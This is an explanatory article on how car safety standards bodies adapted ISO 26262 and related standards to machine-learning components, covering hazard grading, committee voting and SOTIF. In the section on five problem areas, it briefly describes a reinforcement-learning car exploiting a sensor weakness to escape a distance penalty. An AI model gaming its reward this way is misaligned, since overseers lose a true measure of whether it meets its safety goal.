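# How functional safety standards bodies adapted to machine learning, and what that suggests for AI standards

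## What does a functional safety standard do, and who writes it?

Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on its electrical, electronic and software systems working correctly. A control unit that misreads a sensor and brakes when it shouldn't is a functional safety problem, whereas a burst brake hose is a mechanical one. The main functional safety standard for cars is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011 and revised in 2018.

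ISO 26262 assumes that a developer can specify what software should do and then check that it does so. Machine learning broke that assumption, because nobody writes down the rules a trained network uses to detect a pedestrian in a camera image. The automotive committees spent more than a decade responding and produced two further documents, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. European committees now have a comparable job under the EU's AI Act, and the same problem arises for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether any of the automotive committees' experience carries over depends on how a functional safety standard works for an ordinary component and how its writers reach agreement.

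### Unintended braking, from hazard to test

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), written for the US road safety regulator, gives an unusually complete public example. It applies the first phase of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 to an ordinary braking system, which has hydraulic brakes and electronic antilock braking, traction control and stability control.

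The work starts with hazard analysis. For each of fifteen commands that the driver or the control unit can give, the team considered what would happen if the command came when it should not, failed to come, came too early or too late, or was too strong or too weak. They found 159 unsafe cases, each leading to at least one of nine hazards for the vehicle as a whole. One is unintended deceleration, in which the control unit raises the brake pressure although neither the driver nor any other system has requested braking.

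The team then rated each hazard in concrete driving situations, of which they wrote out 201, on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure is the likelihood that the car is in that situation at all, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability, for instance a tenth of driving time).
- Controllability is the chance that the driver or someone else can still avoid the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

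A lookup table in ISO 26262 turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). A rating of "QM", below A, means that ordinary quality management is enough. If none of the three classes is zero, the result depends only on the sum of their numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

A potentially fatal hazard can therefore get a modest grade. If the car yaws unexpectedly while the driver swerves and brakes hard at high speed, people may die and the driver can do little about it (S3, C3). But drivers seldom make that manoeuvre (E2), so the grade is B. Losing control of the car's speed while braking hard in heavy traffic is rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives D. Each hazard's final grade is the worst it received in any situation, and unintended deceleration was graded D.

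The arithmetic is less exact than it looks. For another hazard, unintended propulsion, the analysts agreed on severity and exposure but not on controllability. For the same scenario of driving fast through heavy traffic, one gave C2 and another C3. A one-step difference in controllability can change the ASIL by a full level. Becker and colleagues recorded the hazard as ASIL C, with a footnote that they had not reached consensus.

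From each hazard the team derived a safety goal, which is a requirement on the whole vehicle. The goal here reads "Prevent unintended vehicle deceleration under all vehicle operating conditions", at ASIL D. How much deceleration counts as unintended is for the manufacturer to decide, and 0.2 g is one threshold in use. Below the eight safety goals sit 198 functional safety requirements on the system and its parts. Several serve the braking goal:

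- The control unit must check its braking algorithm periodically and screen commands for validity.
- Stability control, when it activates, must not slow the car unintentionally.
- If a fault leaves the control unit unable to control braking torque, the system must switch off its electronic functions, leave the driver with plain mechanical braking and show a red warning.

Such reactions have to happen within the time that a fault can persist before it becomes dangerous, typically some 150 to 250 milliseconds.

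The ASIL passes from the hazard to the goal and then to the requirements, and it determines how much work the developer has to do. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) counts 75 techniques in the standard's software part, each with a degree of recommendation for each ASIL. For handling errors, graceful degradation (losing some functions while keeping the essential ones) is highly recommended at ASIL C and D, and running independent copies in parallel only at D.

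Functional safety in ISO 26262 means the absence of *unreasonable* risk from malfunctions, not the absence of all risk. The standard defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". That definition leaves a lot open, but in practice, as Becker and colleagues explain it, a developer deals with unreasonable risk by following the standard's recommendations, and the industry's own norms treat the remaining risk as acceptable.

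The last step is testing. For unintended deceleration, Becker and colleagues proposed a test in which a car travels at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic while the driver brakes lightly. Testers then inject a fault by making the control unit issue a spurious braking command, short-circuiting the connection to the brake pressure sensor, or exposing the electronics to electromagnetic interference. The system should detect the fault, brake correctly, move to a safe state and alert the driver.

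All of these tests start from a malfunction. ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) expressly excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. If a braking system does exactly what its designers specified, but they specified too little, the resulting hazard falls outside the standard.

### The V-model and the parent standard

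Matching a test to a safety goal is part of the V-model, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) gives as the reference process for product development. Going down the left arm of the V, engineers specify the product in increasing detail: goals for the vehicle, requirements for the system, an architecture for the software, and a design for each unit of code. Going up the right arm, they test against the specification at the same height on the left. They check each unit of code against its design, then the assembled software against the architecture, and eventually the finished vehicle against the safety goals.

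The benefit is that an assessor can trace code that calculates braking torque to the requirement it fulfils, and from there to the safety goal and the hazard. But a test against an incomplete specification leaves the missing part untested. It is reasonable to demand a complete specification for a braking algorithm, but not for a component that learned from examples, because a training set is necessarily incomplete, as Salay and colleagues pointed out.

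ISO 26262 is the automotive adaptation of an older standard, IEC 61508. IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO's sister organisation for electrical technology. Its ideas came largely from chemical and process plants, where accidents such as those at Seveso and Bhopal had shown how much harm a failed safeguard could do. The automotive committee kept the idea of integrity levels and worked out its own way of assigning them.

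The second edition extended ISO 26262 to trucks, buses and motorcycles. It exempts systems that were already in production or under development when it was published, so a new edition takes some time to affect vehicles on the road.

### How an ISO committee decides

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Companies have no vote. TC 22/SC 32, a subcommittee of the technical committee on road vehicles, is responsible for ISO 26262. Any national body may join the subcommittee as a participating member (P-member), which must vote on drafts and contribute to meetings, or as an observing member, which receives the documents and may comment.

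Working groups of experts do the drafting. Under the procedural rules that ISO/IEC (2026) publish as their *Directives*, P-members appoint most of these experts, but the experts then act in a personal capacity and do not officially represent the body that sent them. (The automotive documents went through under earlier editions of these rules.)

An International Standard normally passes through these stages:

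1. Someone proposes the project. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must commit experts to it.
2. The working group writes a draft and revises it until its members agree.
3. The committee circulates the draft for comments, for eight to sixteen weeks at a time, and repeats this until the chair judges that there is consensus.
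4. All national bodies, inside and outside the committee, vote on an enquiry draft over twelve weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the committee then makes technical changes, it will usually put a final draft to a six-week vote with the same thresholds.

Abstentions do not count in the two ballots on the draft, and neither do negative votes that come without technical reasons.

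"Consensus" here means general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". It need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders decide which interests are concerned and whether the opposition is important enough to matter, which gives the chair a good deal of discretion. They must try in good faith to resolve opposition that matters, but they need not succeed, and ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is not a veto. A lost argument may therefore be recorded only in the minutes, which outsiders rarely see. BSI's *Different types of standards* contrasts consensus with majority voting, but the process for an ISO standard includes both. The experts and the committee look for consensus, and then the national bodies vote.

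A full International Standard is one of several kinds of document a committee can publish. The others need less agreement.

| Document | When a committee uses it | Vote needed to publish | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | The subject is mature enough for settled rules | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | No fixed limit; first review within five years |
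| Technical Specification (TS) | The subject is still developing, or agreement on a full standard is out of reach for now | Two-thirds of P-members voting | No fixed limit; first review within five years |
| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | The market needs something urgently | Simple majority of P-members voting | Six years at most, then conversion or withdrawal |
| Technical Report (TR) | The committee wants to inform, for example about the state of the art | Simple majority of P-members voting | No fixed limit; first review within five years |

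A Technical Report cannot contain requirements or even recommendations. The other three can contain requirements, so a reader who looks only at the text of a PAS could easily mistake it for a full standard. The two differ in how many countries had to agree and how long the document can last. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, better known as ISO/PAS 8800, came out in December 2024. The committee therefore has until about the end of 2030 to turn it into another type of document or let it lapse, and ISO already lists it as due for revision.

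### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO's publication of a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. A standard like ISO 26262 gets its force from other sources, most immediately from contracts. Carmakers buy much of their electronics from suppliers, and the standard includes requirements for the relationship between customer and supplier. A carmaker can order a brake control unit developed to ASIL D and require the supplier to deliver evidence that it was. A supplier who cannot produce that evidence is likely to lose the order, even if the law does not require it.

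Courts also put some pressure on manufacturers to follow standards. After a crash, an injured person's lawyer can ask why the manufacturer did less than a published standard recommends, and a judge may treat the standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done. Following the standard helps the manufacturer's defence but does not guarantee that it will win.

A vehicle model needs official permission, called type approval, before it can be sold in the EU and many other markets. The manufacturer has to convince the authority that the car's electronic controls are safe, and work already done under ISO 26262 is obvious evidence to offer. The United States does not require type approval, and manufacturers certify their own cars against federal rules.

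The EU uses a stronger tool, the harmonised standard, for many other products, and chose it for AI too. This is a European standard written at the request of the European Commission to support a particular law. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that thinks the product is unlawful has to show it. The standard remains voluntary, and a company that ignores it can still comply with the law but must demonstrate its compliance without the presumption.

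A standard reaches that point in six steps. The EU first adopts a law with broad requirements, such as the AI Act's demand for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The Commission then sends the European standards bodies a standardisation request, which names the legal requirements that the standards should cover. A committee drafts the standards. For the AI Act, this is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not write the text. In a public enquiry, the national standards bodies then open the draft to comment and vote on it. After the standard is published, the Commission assesses whether it reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and an annex shows which clause covers which legal requirement. The presumption of conformity begins only with the citation, so a company that follows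 a finished but uncited standard must still prove that it complies with the law.

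## Why did learned components not fit the car safety standards?

The oldest guidance on AI in functional safety comes from IEC 61508, the general standard behind ISO 26262, and it is not about machine learning. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. In a late draft of the software part, IEC (1997) listed techniques for designing a software architecture and rated each one for each level. "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" had no recommendation either way at SIL 1 and was "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer could still use the technique after writing down the reasons and getting the assessor to agree.

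The entry covered software that supervises a running system, forecasts faults and corrects them, rather than software that looks for pedestrians. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009) reproduces the description of the technique from the text of 2000. The software's rules "might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these", and the description's two references are a 1986 conference paper on automatic programming and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which reason with hand-written rules. IEC gave the same ratings to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system moves its software onto whatever hardware still works after a failure. So IEC was probably objecting more to safety systems that rearrange themselves while running than to AI itself.

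Some engineers read the entry more broadly. A safety engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices took it to mean that no one should use AI above SIL 1. In his blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, published shortly before the second edition of ISO 26262, he noted that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 had kept the rating. He found no mention of AI in ISO 26262, so in theory the guidance in IEC 61508 applied to cars too, yet carmakers seemed to be using AI widely.

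A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The main difficulty was that there may be no specification to derive anything from or to check the component against.

### Specifying by example

*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* set out this problem in 2012, the year after the first edition of ISO 26262. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, who wrote the paper, worked for TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, and Bosch, a large supplier. The paper covered driver assistance, not self-driving cars.

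Antilock brakes and stability control rely on physical models of the car's own motion that are complete enough for engineers to derive a full specification from them. An emergency braking system also has to interpret the world outside the car and predict what other drivers will do. If it used only physical constraints, with no assumptions about other people's behaviour, it could not determine that a collision was unavoidable until a few hundred milliseconds before impact. It therefore has to rely on assumptions that will sometimes be false.

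The weakness arises when engineers turn a safety goal into a specification. If the goal is to prevent unintended emergency braking, they have to translate "unintended" into a testable requirement, such as that the system must not brake if it has detected no obstacle. That step depends on a model of the environment. ISO 26262 has engineers verify that each level of the design matches the level above it, but not that this model is adequate.

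A model can be inadequate because it is too simple. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a 2009 German court case about an airbag whose designers had in effect equated a crash with a certain acceleration. A pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag went off and caused an accident, although nobody had made a programming error.

The problem is worse when engineers have only samples to work from, as in machine learning. They may have thousands of hours of labelled driving video, but this covers a tiny share of possible situations, and nothing specifies the right answer for the rest. A straight line can fit a handful of points from a sine curve quite well and still be badly wrong elsewhere. Engineers can estimate the error from an ordinary simplification in advance, but they cannot do this for a learned model because it does not exist until they have built much of the system and trained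 it.

Spanfelner and colleagues gave the example of a radar-based emergency brake that mistakes a coke can or a gully cover for a car because the radar does not measure height. A different sensor might solve that case but not the general problem, which they described as "fundamental and not avoidable". They called it functional insufficiency, meaning a shortfall in what a system can do, or in what its designers specified, that can cause harm even though nothing has broken.

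### A pedestrian recogniser in the V-model

Salay and colleagues gave a simpler example of the argument in 2017, asking what the specification is for recognising a pedestrian. Following such a component down one side of the V-model and up the other helps clarify the argument.

For a component that detects pedestrians, the hazard is that the car hits one, the safety goal is to avoid this, and the requirement to "identify pedestrians" traces easily back to both. The difficulty starts at the next level down, where engineers have to state which camera images contain a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) tries a rule that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up, is very likely a pedestrian. The rule misses someone in a wheelchair, someone with one arm, and someone whose head is behind another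 object. It also uses the words "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian" is.

So the developers collect labelled images instead. Their lower-level design documents describe the number of layers, the learning algorithm and the code for each artificial neuron, but much the same documents could describe a network that recognises traffic signs. Only training turns the network into a pedestrian recogniser, and no design document specifies what the trained weights should be.

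Unit tests can show that each neuron does its arithmetic correctly. Spanfelner and colleagues accepted the need for this check, but it gives no evidence that the network meets the safety goal. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification methods for machine learning in cars, names two practices in ISO 26262's software part that need special treatment for a neural network. One is code inspection, because an inspector can learn almost nothing from the weights. The other is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run. Testing a few images may run every line of a network's code without showing how it behaves on other images.

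Tests of the whole component on labelled images are relevant, but they show compliance only on those images, not with the safety goal in general. If the finished car fails to brake for a pedestrian, engineers cannot trace the failure to a line of code that violates a requirement. They can trace requirements from the hazard down to "identify pedestrians", and from the network's design to its code, but they cannot trace "identify pedestrians" to the network's design.

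Salay and colleagues proposed specifying the properties that can be specified. For example, if a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall (about 2.7 metres), software can reject any taller object that the network labels a pedestrian. This would stop the car from braking for a lamp post, which is useful because needless emergency braking can cause a collision with the traffic behind. The check would not catch a litter bin mistaken for a child. It also would not help with the more dangerous error, overlooking a real pedestrian, because there would be no detection to check.

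Salay and Czarnecki, who lowered the limit to eight feet, also used it in a fallback rule. When the network is unsure, the car can treat every object under eight feet as a pedestrian. This errs on the side of caution and causes more false alarms, but it works only if the network's confidence reliably indicates when it is wrong. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) warned that networks can be wrong with high confidence, particularly on input unlike their training data. Neither use of the height limit catches a pedestrian whom the network confidently overlooks. Better estimates of uncertainty existed, but one, for a steering network, required running the network 128 times for each estimate.

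### Opacity, errors, gaps and instability

The missing specification was not the only obstacle. Salay and colleagues listed four properties of learned components that make them hard to assess.

Opacity matters because assessors gain much of their confidence in a component from reading it. Some learned models are readable. In a Bayesian network for weather forecasting, for example, each node can represent a named variable, such as temperature or precipitation. Neural networks can't be read this way, and more powerful models tend to be harder to read.

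Learned components also have a permanent error rate. ISO 26262 tolerates a very low rate of random hardware failures, since nobody can eliminate them. Software is different because a developer can in principle fix every error that a test reveals. Salay and Czarnecki read the rules on unit testing to mean that each failed test case is therefore serious at every ASIL. Being right on 99% of test images would be a normal result for a machine learning detector, but under this reading the detector has a serious failure on one image in a hundred. The measured error rate is also only an estimate, and the rate on the road may be higher.

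The training data have gaps, which tend to involve dangerous situations. These situations are rare, so even a perfectly representative data set contains few of them. Streets also change after the developers finish collecting data.

The fourth property is instability, which matters because retraining is the obvious way to fix an error. Training twice on the same data can produce two networks that behave alike but differ greatly inside, and new data can change the result again. With conventional code, an assessor can often concentrate on the function that changed, but a developer who retrains a network to correct one mistake can't simply reuse the previous safety assessment.

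Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262's software part these problems made unusable. They calculated the share of verification methods (such as reviews and code analysis) and testing methods that remained usable, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones, and averaged the result across the four ASILs.

| What the developer lacks | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
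|---|---|---|
| A specification | 50% | 52% |
| An implementation that people can interpret | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians lacks both a full specification and an interpretable implementation, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply to it. The lack of an interpretable implementation hardly affects testing, because a tester needs only inputs and expected outputs.

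### Five problem areas

In 2017, Salay and colleagues analyzed all ten parts of the first edition of ISO 26262. They found that machine learning caused problems in only two, the hazard analysis and the software part, and grouped these problems into five areas.

The first problem was that automation can create hazards without malfunctioning. Drivers who rely on it may stop paying attention, and over time they may lose the skill to take over. ISO 26262 already required developers to consider foreseeable misuse, but being out of practice is not misuse, so Salay and colleagues wanted a broader definition of "hazard". They worried less about reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A car penalized for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers the distance. The existing rules cover this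 failure because engineers can trace it to a fault in the reward.

The second area, faults, needed little change. A learned component can have faults of its own, such as a bad training set or an unsuitable network structure, and the standard should require tools that look for them. But the resulting failure is always a wrong output for some input, and ordinary software fails that way too.

Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard require complete specifications only where they are possible. Elsewhere, it should require partial specifications and set requirements for the training data. They doubted that more data alone could bring the error rate low enough for a high ASIL, so they also wanted protection around the component. For example, a system could use two recognisers with different training sets and treat disagreement between them as a sign of a possible error. Another option was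 to let the learned component choose only from a set of known safe actions, called a "safety envelope".

The fourth area was how much of a system should use machine learning. Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging end-to-end designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Experts were later divided on this question.

Finally, they looked at the 75 software techniques in the standard. They assessed them on the assumption that learned components would sit inside a conventionally programmed architecture, and published detailed results for the 34 techniques that apply to individual units. Each technique went into one of three groups:

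- Some work without modification. Most of these treat the component as a closed box, like tests at boundary values. Fault injection also works, since a tester can break links in a network or change its weights at random.
- Some need adapting. In a walk-through, for instance, reviewers go through the code step by step, which they cannot do directly with a neural network.
- Some concern program code and have no equivalent. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes is meaningless for a trained model.

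About 40% of the unit-level techniques fell into the last group, and the share was much the same whether or not the standard highly recommended them. Mohseni and colleagues, among others, later cited this figure. It is rough because it reflects the judgement of three researchers and gives a naming rule the same weight as a major test method. Probably more important, the highly recommended techniques that worked unchanged applied mostly at the lower ASILs, so the standard offered the least ready-made help where the risk was greatest.

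Part of the mismatch had little to do with machine learning. The standard's techniques are designed for languages such as C, which also makes it hard to use functional programming. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard state the purpose of a technique rather than its details, for example by replacing the rule on variable names with a requirement for "accepted clarity increasing techniques". That would leave room for new methods, but someone would still have to decide which ones count as accepted.

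### Two proposals for repair

Spanfelner and colleagues wanted to treat functional insufficiencies roughly as ISO 26262 treats random hardware failures, by estimating how often they occur. For a camera system, the developer would list what can disturb recognition and build a test suite that combines these factors. The developer would then use the rate of false detections in the tests to estimate how often the whole vehicle will violate its safety goal, state the level of confidence in that estimate, and compare it with an accepted rate. Monitoring would continue after the car went on sale.

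The accepted rate is the sensitive part. Spanfelner and colleagues proposed that the company responsible for the system set it at first, and hoped that a consortium of carmakers and suppliers would later agree on a common figure. But they wanted companies to share a method. If every company invented its own, they argued, nobody could compare products, and a company would have little to rely on in a liability case.

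Salay and Czarnecki kept closer to the existing standard, which for software relies more on rigorous development than on measured error rates. They went through the standard's software part requirement by requirement, adapted what they could and added new requirements where they found gaps.

Their first addition was a decision gate that requires engineers to program any safety requirement they can fully specify, instead of using machine learning for it. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot be fully specified, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can, since suitable sensors and signal processing can do it. Because every pedestrian is an obstacle, the second requirement is enough for a car that only has to avoid collisions, but not for a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which is the person.

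Where machine learning is necessary, the adapted standard would replace the complete specification with a partial specification and a specification for the data set. The partial specification should be the strongest that the developer can write. Besides limits such as the height rule, it can include invariants, which require that certain changes to the input leave the output the same. If *F* is the recogniser, *I* an image and *g* a change such as adding snow, the requirement is *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*). A developer can check this without defining a pedestrian, and can use the same change to produce more training images. However, a recogniser that misses someone both with and without snow would still pass. The data set must cover the range of possible inputs and represent the riskier ones more heavily.

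Developers would also have to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job and show that it relies on features with a causal link to the answer. For example, the model could not use an image's average brightness to detect pedestrians, even if brightness correlated with their presence in the data. Developers would have to analyse why each test passed or failed, because a network can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

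In 2018, it was doubtful that anyone could meet all these requirements with a neural network. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledged that researchers were still working out the content of many of their requirements and had yet to agree on most good practice in machine learning. This is a serious problem for a standard built on rigour, since rigour reduces risk only if the prescribed methods are known to work.

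### The second edition

Spanfelner and colleagues had asked the committee to cover functional insufficiencies in the second edition of ISO 26262. They argued that every system that relies on a model has such insufficiencies, so excluding them consistently would mean excluding airbags and stability control too, which would make the standard "largely useless".

The second edition of ISO 26262 came out in December 2018 and still covered only malfunctions. Automotive IQ's *What challenges does autonomous driving pose to ISO 26262 Part II?*, a trade article from the year before, had reported that the update would not address autonomous driving as such. Radlak (2019) wrote in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* that the new edition's requirements and recommendations "do not cover specific properties of machine learning algorithms". As a workaround, Radlak,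 who worked for the safety consultancy exida, proposed that developers record their data set requirements and performance measures in the documents that the standard already asked for.

ISO/PAS 21448, a separate document in preparation at the same time, covered functional insufficiencies. Salay and Czarnecki observed that it dealt with the limits of sensors and algorithms in hazard analysis and vehicle tests, but not in software development. A team training a pedestrian recogniser therefore still had no equivalent of the detailed rules for programmers.

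The general standards moved slowly as well. In January 2024, ISO/IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) as a Technical Report, with an annex on how IEC 61508 applies to AI. Commenting on the report in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) wrote that how to verify and validate machine learning in safety-critical systems was still "an open question". The same year, ISO reviewed the software part of its *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) and confirmed it as current. That December, the automotive committee published its own gap analysis in an annex to ISO/PAS 8800.

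## How did the committees deal with failures that are not faults?

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking drives towards a low sun. Glare washes out the camera image, so the software does not detect a pedestrian crossing the road, and the car does not brake. Every component has worked as designed, and a new camera of the same type would have missed the pedestrian too. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so it does not apply to this accident.

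The automotive committee wrote a second document for failures that are not faults. ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO/PAS 21448) as a provisional specification in 2019 and replaced it with a full International Standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. Both cover the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse.

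### From low sun to a collision

The 2019 document used the term "functional insufficiency" without defining it. ISO (2022) defined it as a shortfall in specification or performance, much as Spanfelner and colleagues had. For example, a car may fail to handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it, or a sensor's range may be too short.

An insufficiency does no harm until something in the driving scenario activates it. ISO calls this a triggering condition. In the example, the chain runs as follows:

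1. Low sun (the triggering condition) meets a camera system that copes badly with glare (the functional insufficiency).
2. The camera system reports an empty road.
3. No other sensor makes up for the error, so the car as a whole behaves hazardously and keeps going.
4. A pedestrian is in the way and the driver does not brake in time, so the car hits the pedestrian.

Misuse can enter this chain in two places. A driver who switches on a motorway function in town may trigger the error, because the car may not react to a stop sign. A driver who falls asleep does not cause the error but can no longer correct it. A camera that checks whether the driver is awake can have insufficiencies of its own, and an accident may happen only if both the camera and the driving function fall short at once. Deliberate tampering is outside the scope.

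### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| **Unknown** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

When development starts, Areas 2 and 3 may be too large. Once someone discovers a hazardous scenario, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2. If the developers then improve the function or restrict its use, the scenario can move to Area 1. The 2019 document requires developers to reduce Area 2 to an acceptably small size and support this with statistics. The requirement for Area 3 is much looser, since developers have to do as much as they can "with an acceptable level of effort".

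The 2019 document also requires less than ISO 26262 does. Only the objectives of each step are mandatory, so a company can choose its own methods. It can claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it has met them.

### An emergency brake, from specification to release

An annex to the 2019 document applies the whole process to a radar-based emergency brake. The example closely resembles the one that Spanfelner and colleagues described in 2012, including the drinks can.

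In the specification, the developers describe the function, its sensors and their known limits. In this example, the radar measures the distance to an obstacle ahead, and the car brakes if a collision is imminent.

The hazard is needless emergency braking in heavy traffic, which may cause the car behind to hit the one that brakes. The developers consider severity and controllability much as they would under ISO 26262, but do not assign an ASIL. If the braking could not hurt anyone, or people could generally control the situation, the developers don't need to take further measures. Otherwise the developers set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk they have to stay below.

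To find triggering conditions, the developers ask which situations would expose each component's known limits, and they go through lists of weather, road shapes and objects to see which might confuse the system. For example, manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans can return a radar echo that looks like an obstacle. The developers may leave a triggering condition alone if it causes hazardous events rarely enough and no particular situation always produces the failure. Without the second test, a car that always brakes hard at one particular metal structure could pass because such events are rare across the fleet, even though it would fail every day for someone who commutes past that structure.

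To reduce the risk, developers can improve the sensors or algorithms, restrict the function, hand control to the driver, or make misuse less likely. For example, when afternoon sun blinds a camera, the system can continue with radar and other sensors but with less control over the car. In the radar example, the developers limit how hard or how long the car may brake. The radar still mistakes the can for an obstacle, but a collision from behind would be less severe. The developers then add the limit to the specification and repeat the analysis.

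**Known scenarios.** The developers test the manhole covers and cans on a track, in simulation or on long drives. In the annex, they eliminate every known scenario except a *moving* can. They accept that one because they assume a can very rarely rolls in front of a car, but the annex gives no figure for how often this happens.

**Unknown scenarios.** Test drivers then cover long distances in conditions that represent the market where the car will be sold, and engineers add tests where they suspect errors. Another annex suggests places and conditions to test, including the long shadows of a line of trucks, snow thrown up by a plough, Las Vegas at night and Seoul in rush hour. It also suggests telling some drivers that they are testing the sound system.

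Before release, reviewers check that the tests covered every specified use and that the car can reach a low-risk state when necessary. If enough testing has also revealed no dangerous behaviour, they recommend acceptance. If it has revealed some, they can still recommend conditional acceptance, provided there is evidence that the risk is not unreasonable. Otherwise they recommend rejection.

The 2022 standard added a further step, in which the manufacturer monitors cars on the road and resolves problems that appear after the sale.

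### Where an acceptance criterion comes from

The 2019 document uses accident statistics to set a target for how rare the emergency brake's false alarms must be. The target is meant to keep rear-end collisions within their present rate, on the assumption that the public accepts that rate.

The first step is a simulation of two cars travelling at the same speed. The one in front brakes for no reason, at up to 0.9 g. The computer draws the gap between the cars and the second driver's reaction time at random, many times over, and counts how often they collide. The target distance between false alarms at a given speed limit is then

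*D* = *C* × (*N* × *K* / *A*) × *P*

where *N* is the number of cars in the country, *K* the distance each travels in a year, *A* the number of rear-end collisions a year at that speed limit, *P* the share of false alarms that end in a collision, and *C* a safety margin.

In an invented example, 40 million cars each travel 12,000 km a year and together have 40,000 such collisions a year, or one per 12 million km. If one false alarm in ten causes a collision, false alarms can be ten times as frequent as collisions, so the target is one false alarm per 1.2 million km before any margin.

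Without the margin *C*, this target would let false alarms cause as many rear-end collisions as already happen, yet ISO gives no value for *C*. ISO also cautions that the target is theoretical, and that a company still has to judge whether to act when a false alarm occurs in a car it has sold.

Companies may use other principles. One, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones, so a company can offset more risk from one hazard with less from another. Another requires reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Two companies could therefore follow the same document and accept different levels of risk. Intel (2019) objected to this in a presentation at the US standards institute NIST, calling SOTIF "open to interpretation" in a way that would produce different definitions of safety. According to UNECE's *Safety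 of The Intended Functionality (SOTIF)* (2019), UN vehicle regulators also discussed how to define an acceptable minimum level of safety when an ISO expert presented the document to them early that year.

### Why is this not part of ISO 26262?

Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards* reports that SOTIF was originally going to be Part 14 of ISO 26262, but its scope and complexity delayed the second edition so much that it became a separate draft. The article does not name a source. Yoshida (2019), in *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262*, quotes Kurt Shuler of the chip technology company Arteris, who said that the decision to make it a separate standard was a "close vote" and that sceptics questioned the need for it. The two accounts are compatible, but neither records who voted which way. The split came fairly early, since Griessnig and Schnellbach (2017),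 in *Development of the 2nd Edition of the ISO 26262*, cite a separate SOTIF draft dated February 2017.

The same people largely stayed in charge. Working Group 8, which is responsible for ISO 26262, also wrote ISO 21448. Luxinnovation, Luxembourg's innovation agency, counted about a hundred delegates at an October 2019 meeting on both standards.

In the 2022 standard, ISO gives a technical reason for the separation. It concedes that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, which ISO 26262 already covers, but argues that they need different measures because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe.

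Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) give potholes as an example in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the framework behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. If nobody has specified that an automated car should slow down for potholes, hitting one at full speed is not a malfunction. Werling and colleagues doubt that a second standard was the right remedy, because developers have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent, and other industries treat a safe intended function as part of functional safety.

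The separation also meant deciding which systems ISO 21448 would cover. Spanfelner and colleagues had warned that airbags and stability control have functional insufficiencies too. The standard excludes both, on the grounds that engineers already have well-trusted ways to design and test them. Whether it covers a system therefore depends partly on how unfamiliar the system is.

### From driver assistance to all levels of automation

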